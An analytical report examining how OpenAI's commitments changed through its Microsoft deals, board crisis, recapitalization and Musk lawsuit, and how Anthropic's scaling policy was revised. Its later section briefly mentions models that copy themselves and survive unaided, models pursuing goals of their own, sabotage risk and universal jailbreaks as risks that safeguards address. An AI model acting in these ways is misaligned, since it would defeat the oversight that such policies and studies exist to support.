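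This mutual dependence helps explain why OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology, even though Microsoft's license was called exclusive, and why Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, which still controlled the company. Microsoft did get the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial.

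If need alone determined the concessions, OpenAI should have made the most serious ones in 2019, when it had little money and, by Nadella's account, no other willing investor. The approval right fits that prediction, but the AGI clause and the cap were loosened in 2023, when investors could see that OpenAI had one of the most successful products ever released.

This is partly consistent with the dependence argument. OpenAI needed ten times as much money in 2023 as in 2019, and the talks began before ChatGPT existed. An exclusive contract also prevented OpenAI from buying computing elsewhere, so its fame did not help it much in the negotiation.

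The simplest explanation for why these particular terms changed is that they had started to matter to Microsoft. OpenAI's need doesn't explain why it was these terms and not others. In 2019 few people at Microsoft can have worried about the company losing its rights to AGI, or about what would happen if it earned more than $20 billion on a $1 billion investment. By 2023 both were serious possibilities, so they were worth bargaining over. Across the three deals, Microsoft's potential gain from changing a term predicts when the term changed at least as well as OpenAI's lack of alternatives does.

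Competition with Google probably contributed to the changes by making both companies want to move fast. It can't explain them directly, since neither the cap on returns nor the AGI clause slowed OpenAI's research.

The choice of exhibits may also exaggerate OpenAI's weakness. Musk's lawyers were more likely to file the email in which Altman offered to move from the term sheet than any email in which he refused a request from Microsoft, so the public record would look much the same even if he often refused. The contract terms support the claim that Microsoft's rights grew, but the claim that OpenAI yielded because it had no choice depends more on selected emails and testimony.

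### The board dismisses Altman, November 2023

None of the three deals had changed the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board did not need permission from anyone, including Microsoft.

Relations between some directors and management had been poor for a while. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being well informed and that the company's procedures for decisions affecting the mission were inadequate. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed it about this release. In a report for other directors, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief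 scientist and a director, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. In their public statement, they said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company that day. Scott wrote over the weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would leave too.

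By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ people from OpenAI. Nadella announced on Sunday night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, and Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's staff. It estimated that hiring them all and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. Hundreds of employees said they would go. On Tuesday the directors, including Sutskever, agreed to bring Altman back.

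Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much easier to carry out. Resigning in protest would normally have meant giving up shares worth a fortune, but Microsoft was ready to replace them. The directors could still refuse to reinstate Altman, but they might have ended up governing a company with hardly any staff. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

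It is less clear that Microsoft's offer decided the matter. Employees were promising to resign before Microsoft had offered them anything, and other AI companies would gladly have hired them. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the staff was not his preference, and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join competitors. The price Microsoft was prepared to pay also shows how much it needed these people. The board lost mainly because it depended on its employees, and Microsoft's money made that dependence more dangerous for the board.

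Microsoft then had a say in who would replace the directors. Altman texted its executives to ask whether particular candidates were acceptable. After the court released the names, GeekWire reported that Scott had answered "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

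Nadella stressed that Altman had started these conversations and that the board could have ignored his views. The board did have the formal power to do so, but Altman, who was negotiating his own return, asked Microsoft whether it could "live with" the final list of three directors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought one of them, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, was too risky a choice. Summers joined anyway, so Microsoft did not control the outcome.

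When asked in court why none of the directors he suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. So the people choosing a board meant to guard a safety mission were mostly concerned with stability. The messages don't show whether the new directors made less cautious decisions as a result.

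The crisis does not count as erosion, because the board kept its legal right to dismiss Altman. But anyone considering using that right again would remember what happened the first time. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* questions whether the board will ever again meaningfully oppose the chief executive or the business.

Meyer's *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (2023) cited reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat on OpenAI's enlarged board. Microsoft pushed for and got an observer seat, which let it follow the board's work without being a director. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer needed the seat, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

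## What changed once OpenAI had other partners, 2024 to 2026

In January 2025 Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. Over the next fifteen months OpenAI gave up the cap on investors' returns and then the AGI clause, the two terms that had limited Microsoft most. If OpenAI had weakened these terms because it depended on Microsoft, it should have been more likely to keep them once it could get computing from other companies.

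### A plan older than the new suppliers

Microsoft's exclusivity ended in stages, starting in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give it the chance to supply any new capacity before turning to a rival. That summer OpenAI arranged to run services on Google's cloud, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, but until April 2026 only Microsoft could host OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

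OpenAI announced its plan to end the caps in December 2024, before any of this. The business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would also get shares and spend the proceeds on causes such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the business. OpenAI chose to remove the caps while it was still tied to Microsoft, so the timing is less of a problem for the dependence argument than it first looks. But OpenAI already had other investors, having raised $6.6 billion two months earlier from a group that included Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

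In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but it still intended to end the caps on investors' profits. The attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the conversion. OpenAI probably kept the nonprofit in control but not the caps because the attorneys general insisted on control and accepted the loss of the caps.

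### SoftBank's deadline and Microsoft's veto

The new investors made their funding depend on the conversion. Those who invested in October 2024 could reportedly ask for a refund if OpenAI had not converted within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not convert by the end of the year. OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft, which had held a right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure since 2019.

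A second funder can strengthen the first funder's bargaining position if the first can veto something the second wants. SoftBank's offer did this for Microsoft. If Microsoft refused to approve the restructuring, OpenAI would keep its old structure and could now also lose as much as $20 billion in new funding. OpenAI also faced a deadline, so delays in the negotiations put more pressure on it.

Microsoft also had good reason to sign. Its contracts capped what it could receive at $92 billion, or $104 billion after the newest cap rose by 20% in January 2025. The stake it got from the conversion was worth about $135 billion on paper, and its value was uncapped. OpenAI might have won Microsoft's consent for less than it gave, but the talks took nearly a year and strained relations between the companies, according to Fortune.

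Mowshowitz rejects the claim that OpenAI had to free its existing investors from their caps. He argues that even if new investors demanded uncapped shares, that was no reason to give hundreds of billions of dollars to people who had already invested under a cap. He also finds the threat of refunds unconvincing, because anyone who bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would be foolish to ask for the original price back at a valuation of $500 billion. This is a good point about the 2024 investors, although the $500 billion valuation may have partly reflected an expectation that the caps would be removed. The point applies less to SoftBank, which had not yet paid most of its money.

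Microsoft's veto is a better answer to Mowshowitz. Microsoft was unlikely to approve a structure that gave new investors unlimited returns and left its own capped. Mowshowitz concedes that OpenAI may already have let itself be put in "a stranglehold". If so, OpenAI was making concessions in 2025 because of a right it had granted in 2019, and finding new suppliers did not remove that right. By Nadella's account, no one else had been willing to invest when OpenAI granted it.

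### What each side got in October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum on September 11, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). They announced the final agreement on October 28, the day OpenAI completed its recapitalization. The table lists the main exchanges, using the terms OpenAI (2025) published. It separates the nonprofit from the business because one could give something up so that the other gained.

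| | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | About 26% of the shares, worth $130 billion, with more if the company reaches a valuation milestone | All profits above the caps, and the power to end Microsoft's access to new models at AGI |
| OpenAI's business | Ordinary shares to sell, a free choice of computing suppliers, and permission to develop some products with other companies | A promise to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services |
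| Microsoft | About 27% of the shares with no cap, rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI, and freedom to pursue AGI itself | Its right of first refusal, any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware, and its chance to block the conversion |

Microsoft's rights after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not define. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was due to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified AGI. But the contract does not count a model's architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as research, so Microsoft would keep access to the parts it needs to run a model.

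The agreement also let Microsoft try to build AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to stay below a limit on computing power, set well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. The old restriction may have been purely commercial, but lifting it allowed one more well-funded company to join the kind of race that OpenAI meant to prevent when it pledged in its 2018 charter to assist a safety-conscious rival.

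One change allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria. This moved the company closer to its founding aims.

### The nonprofit's share at a low and a high value

Matt Levine estimated the old caps at about $272 billion, which we can use to roughly test whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The comparison below of the two arrangements assumes that, under the old one, investors and employees would have taken that much first and the nonprofit would have taken the rest.

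| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $3,000 billion | $2,728 billion | $780 billion |

The nonprofit's shares are worth the same as what it would have had under the caps if OpenAI is valued at about $368 billion. OpenAI's valuation was already around $500 billion in October 2025. At that valuation, the nonprofit has $130 billion in shares and would have had $228 billion under the caps.

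That $98 billion gap probably understates the loss, because a valuation is an average over very different possible outcomes. If OpenAI had an even chance of being worth nothing or $1,000 billion, investors might also value it at $500 billion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would then get either nothing or $728 billion, an average of $364 billion, while its shares would still be worth $130 billion on average. The nonprofit would have received most of the gains from extreme success under the caps, so it gave up more the more uncertain OpenAI's future was.

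Some of these figures make the old arrangement look better for the nonprofit than it was. Investors who joined after Levine's estimate would also have had claims. If all the caps had risen by 20% a year, they would have totaled about $677 billion after five increases, and the company would have had to be worth more than $915 billion for the nonprofit to do better under the old arrangement than with its shares.

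The nonprofit will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many extra shares that would be. If the company were worth $5 trillion, ten times its 2025 valuation, the nonprofit would need about 95% of the shares to match what the original caps would have given it.

The exchange also changed what the nonprofit stands to lose by being cautious. If delaying a model reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the nonprofit would now bear 26% of the loss, whatever the company was worth. Under the caps, it would have borne the whole loss if the company was worth well over $272 billion, and none of it if the company was worth much less. Ending the caps therefore didn't clearly make the nonprofit's incentives worse, although it gave investors an unlimited interest in further growth.

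### What the attorneys general obtained

The nonprofit did better on control, because Delaware's attorney general required that it keep the sole power to appoint and remove the business's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every meeting of the business's board.

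California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the committee may not consider shareholder returns, competitive pressure or market timing, and it can halt a release without formal justification. The nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the mission or any sale of the company's major assets. It must notify the state 21 days before agreeing to a change of mission or control, and the state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, which mainly benefits the state's economy.

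These terms are a weaker version of the protection Schelling recommended, in which a negotiator needs the consent of someone who gains nothing from the deal. The state must receive notice of most changes, including changes to the safety committee's authority, but an attorney general who objects would still have to take action against them. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of stock that it can choose to give up.

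Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the financial terms, called the control provisions about as good as one could hope for once OpenAI had decided to convert. The provisions also preserved the pledge to join forces with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. He would have liked the nonprofit to be able to appoint and dismiss the chief executive directly. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but under the new structure the business's board makes that decision. If the nonprofit disagreed, it would first have to replace the business's directors.

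The mission also takes priority on fewer subjects than the charter did in 2019, when investors and employees signed a statement that put the charter first on everything. Directors of the new corporation must put the mission first only on safety and security, and may balance it against other interests elsewhere. But two state officials now oversee OpenAI's promises, which makes this narrower duty easier to enforce. Under the rule that counts permissions and rights, the recapitalization both eroded and strengthened OpenAI's commitments.

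It is unclear whether the nonprofit will use these powers. The two boards are still allowed to overlap almost entirely. Within a year of the deal, OpenAI needed only one nonprofit director besides Kolter who did not also sit on the business's board. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a partial exception, though he returned after five days.

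### What was left of the AGI clause

The October agreement had already removed the most important part of the AGI clause. Under the original version, OpenAI's board could withhold AGI from Microsoft. From October 2025, Microsoft had rights to every OpenAI model through 2032, including any that counted as AGI. Reaching AGI would now end only Microsoft's exclusivity, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's access to research methods.

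OpenAI also lost the power to decide alone whether it had reached AGI. If it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, and Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. By then the clause mostly determined payments between the two companies. A neutral panel was a sensible way to handle that commercial problem, since OpenAI would save money by declaring AGI early and Microsoft would lose by accepting the claim.

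Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder recalled. OpenAI and Microsoft were then negotiating a contract in which the term determined how long payments and exclusive rights would last. That made it an odd thing for him to say, even though he may have been right about the science.

### The Amazon deal and the end of the clause

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding, including a planned $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI would use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's cloud would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

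The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement that nothing in their relationship had changed. Microsoft's license was still exclusive, and the contract kept its definition of AGI and its process for determining whether AGI had been achieved. Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" access to the models, in which the system keeps no memory of earlier requests. Any stateless requests arising from the Amazon partnership would also run on Azure.

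This left room for a dispute, since an agent that works on a task for hours needs to remember what it has done. Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon would violate the Azure contract, according to The Information, as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Foley writes that Microsoft suggested it might challenge the deal but took no legal action. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the solution themselves.

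They announced it on April 27, two months after the joint statement of February 27. The February statement accurately described the contract, so the new terms didn't break a promise, but the change shows how little a public assurance about a private contract can guarantee. The table compares the October terms, which were still in force in February, with those OpenAI (2026) published in April.

| Subject | From October 2025 | From April 27, 2026 |
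|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Clouds that can sell OpenAI's products | Azure only for the API until AGI, any cloud for some other products | Any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total limit |
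| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of what it earned selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, because payments were now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI did not announce what would happen to Microsoft's rights to research methods, the other provision that had depended on AGI.

Microsoft gave up the most in April. It lost its exclusive license and its exclusive right to host the API, and it accepted a limit on what OpenAI would pay. OpenAI gave up the payments it received from Microsoft and the chance to end its own payments by reaching AGI. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the limit at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. On that projection, the old clause would have saved OpenAI money only if the panel had verified AGI within about two years.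 OpenAI exchanged an uncertain end to its payments for a fairly predictable one, which was useful as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

April mattered much less for the mission than October, when OpenAI took the serious loss of giving up its power to withhold AGI from a commercial partner. In April the nonprofit lost its last contractual right that depended on AGI, which counts as erosion. But Microsoft's exclusivity also ended immediately instead of at some disputed future date, and wider access fits a mission to benefit all of humanity better than one company's monopoly does.

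OpenAI used the clause as a bargaining chip in both deals. In October it needed Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft wanted rights that would outlast AGI, so OpenAI could offer to remove the nonprofit's power to end those rights. The published terms show no separate payment to the nonprofit for this. The nonprofit already controlled the business and had a claim to most of the profits above the caps, so its 26% stake is hard to describe as compensation for the AGI clause as well. In April the gains again went to the business, and the nonprofit benefited only as one shareholder among many.

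OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft can explain the October concession, because only Microsoft could approve the conversion, but it is a poor explanation for what happened in April. By then the conversion was complete, Amazon had offered $50 billion, and OpenAI was strong enough to make Microsoft give up its exclusivity. If OpenAI had wanted to keep a role for AGI in the contract, this was its best opportunity since 2019 to insist on one.

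Some observers thought both companies were weaker than this suggests. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, saw the April agreement as an admission that neither was clearly in the lead any longer. Miller thought it might also ease regulators' concerns about Microsoft locking customers in. Competition could explain why OpenAI wanted to sell through every cloud, but not why the AGI clause had to go, since the clause didn't limit what OpenAI could build or how fast.

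### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a federal court to undo the conversion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that he also sought the removal of Altman and Brockman and up to $134 billion in damages for the nonprofit. His lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust created by Musk's donations. Molo told the jury that the nonprofit's foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that nobody had produced evidence of any conditions on the donations, and that Musk had discussed creating a for-profit company.

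On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not consider whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so.

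Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the question of timing a technicality, The Decoder (2026) reported. He may struggle to win, because the judge said that the deadline for Musk to sue was a question of fact and that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026), and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn such findings. The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims. Local News Matters reported that Molo would ask permission to appeal before the remaining claims were resolved.

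The verdict left the conversion in place and did not settle whether a donor can hold a charity to its founding promises. For now, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's terms. A donor who wants to challenge a future change would be wise to sue quickly, but that is difficult when the important contracts stay secret for years, as the 2021 investment did.

### More partners, and still a great need for capital

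OpenAI and Microsoft remain closely tied. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI still planned to buy the $250 billion of Azure services (24matins, 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*). Malik described a further revision in July (2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*), but the loss of exclusivity he reported was already part of the April agreement.

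The new partners reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft but did not end it. OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", Newsfilter reported. Microsoft also has a lot to lose from a break, since OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders early in 2026, or about $281 billion.

OpenAI's overall need for money kept growing. Fortune (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a public share offering in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, and that Altman had already cited its need for vast amounts of capital as a reason to expect one. New share issues have diluted the nonprofit's stake to about 22.5%. That stake was worth roughly $192 billion at the June valuation, up from $130 billion. The increase supports OpenAI's argument that a smaller part of a larger company can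 be worth more, but it doesn't show that the exchange was fair, because the nonprofit's claim under the old caps would also have grown.

A dependent organization that gains alternatives should try to recover what it lost. OpenAI did recover much from Microsoft, including its choice of suppliers, its freedom to sell through other clouds and some freedom to release open-weight models. There is no public sign that it tried to restore a cap on returns or the power to withhold AGI from a partner. A cap would have put off every large investor, so OpenAI's need for capital can explain why it didn't pursue one, even with many investors competing. The AGI clause, however, mainly threatened Microsoft, and investors such as Amazon might have welcomed a term that could free OpenAI from Microsoft. They might also have disliked the uncertainty, but OpenAI could have reduced that by publishing a clear definition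 and naming the panel. Instead, OpenAI traded the clause away, which suggests that its negotiators valued commercial freedom more than the protection the clause had once offered.

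## Do commitments weaken without a partner demanding it? Company scaling policies

Microsoft had to sign every change to its contracts with OpenAI, so OpenAI may have made each concession in exchange for something it wanted. No investor, supplier or customer signs a company's scaling policy. If these policies weaken anyway, then commitments can weaken without a partner demanding it.

Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, before any other company had one, and has revised it eight times. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was apparently still current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quoted it.

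The policy originally grouped the safeguards it required into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, mainly protects against people with modest resources who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and hoped to specify them as it learned more.

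### Nine versions of one policy

The table classifies the main changes using the earlier definitions of erosion and strengthening. Most rows come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The log only links to an explanation for the February 2026 rewrite, so the rows on that rewrite rely mainly on the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Version | Change | Class |
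|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The longest interval between full rounds of testing grows from three months to six | Erosion |
| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided triggers more testing, but no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | Erosion |
| 2.0 | General requirements replace fixed testing rules, such as a set share of computing for drawing out a model's full ability | Erosion |
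| 2.0 | A wider exception lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival lacks them | Erosion |
| 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of each danger threshold, but the board no longer approves the tests in advance | One strengthening and one erosion |
| 2.0 | A new threshold covers models that can greatly advance AI research | Strengthening |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons | Strengthening |
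| 2.1 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, but promises to review all thresholds at each upgrade | One erosion and one strengthening |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Erosion |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards disappears | Erosion |
| 3.0 | The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher disappears, along with the safety case it required | Erosion |
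| 3.0 | Protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry | Erosion |
| 3.0 | Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally | Strengthening |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer definition of a doubling in AI progress, and a reminder that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Neutral, or erosion for anyone who had read the old threshold more strictly |
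| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Strengthening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear, since the log does not explain whether models will cross it sooner or later |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Erosion |
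| 3.4 | A risk report may leave out the last 30 days before publication | Erosion |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public risk report | Strengthening |

Ten of the nineteen rows show erosion and five show strengthening, but the count means little because the promise to hold back unsafe models matters far more than a 30-day gap in a report. The erosion was mostly in rules on when Anthropic must stop, how it must test and what it must defend against, while the strengthening was mostly in rules on what it must write down and who may check it.

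Version 3.4 departs from this pattern by letting fewer employees see the full report. Anthropic's reason was that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a fast-growing company. That is reasonable, but the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version omits too much.

The log's list of notable changes also omits one of the largest. Williams and Freund found that the first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

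### Rules that changed shortly before they applied

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. It dropped this promise on March 31, 2025, and activated ASL-3 in May. Under the old rule, the ASL-4 tests would have been due by then.

The company explained that dangerous abilities don't emerge in set groups, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. For example, a model might be close to automating research but still be little help with weapons. However, the new promise no longer gives outsiders a date by which tests must exist.

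Anthropic narrowed the insider-threat standard in the same month it activated ASL-3. It argued that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards for any request, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. But a single employee who stole a model and posted it online would give everyone an unguarded copy, which weakens the argument.

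Dependence may have played a part here. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing, so protecting its models against every skilled insider might have required cooperation from companies whose staff it doesn't manage. But there is no evidence that this was its reason or that a cloud provider asked for the change.

Anthropic dropped a third rule in February 2026. The rule required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later. By then Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it still had to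 describe the risk but no longer had to show that it was acceptable.

The timing fits the suspicion that companies keep safety rules only until the rules become a burden. It also fits good-faith correction, because people study a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. Anthropic's replacements for the old rules are better evidence than the timing. A review of thresholds and a sabotage report are useful, but neither would stop the company from releasing a model, and nothing replaced the protection against insiders.

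None of these changes obviously benefited an investor or cloud provider. Anthropic also had little need to please a funder at the time of the February rewrite, since it had announced a $30 billion investment round less than two weeks earlier. A funder could have asked for the change privately before signing, but Anthropic's published reasons concern rivals, testing and politics.

### What replaced the promise to pause

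Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's plans for itself can be much weaker than its recommendations for the industry. One threshold, for example, concerns AI that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of such a model and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security close to SL4,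 a standard from the research institute RAND meant to stop theft by states.

Anthropic will follow the stricter list only under certain conditions. It has made three competitor-contingent commitments, two of which cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
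- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The two rules that could force Anthropic to delay leave a large gap, because a single careless company is enough to release it from both. Suppose three rivals have highly capable models, and two can show that they have contained the danger. The third can't, so the rule about matching competitors doesn't apply. The rule for a leader doesn't apply either, because Anthropic isn't alone in front. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

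Anthropic must explain in its new risk reports, due every three to six months, whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models pose as much. If the company relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under the old exception for rivals, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards without regularly publishing such an analysis.

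Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about 60 pages to the danger that its models might pursue goals of their own, including a list of ways the analysis could be wrong. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies judge whether an omission is that important.

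The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. A nonbinding goal can therefore produce work, although Anthropic chose the goal, set the date and assessed the result.

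### The threshold Anthropic reached nine months later

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people at Anthropic generally understood the old rules to require protecting models against state-backed attackers once AI could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that capability within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar.

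Anthropic met the threshold for accelerated AI research nine months later, by its own forecast. It disclosed this in a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026, and based the judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic measures progress in multiples, so doubling the pace means fitting two years of multiplied gains into one. If computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times, and a company would need a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) in one year to double the pace.

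METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the example above, that would mean a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

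This review is good evidence that the new system can work. An outside organization saw the confidential numbers and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, even though the rule for highly capable models did not yet require a review because the company had not declared any model highly capable. But METR could not change what happened next. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Zinner notes that its redactions covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November decision depended on.

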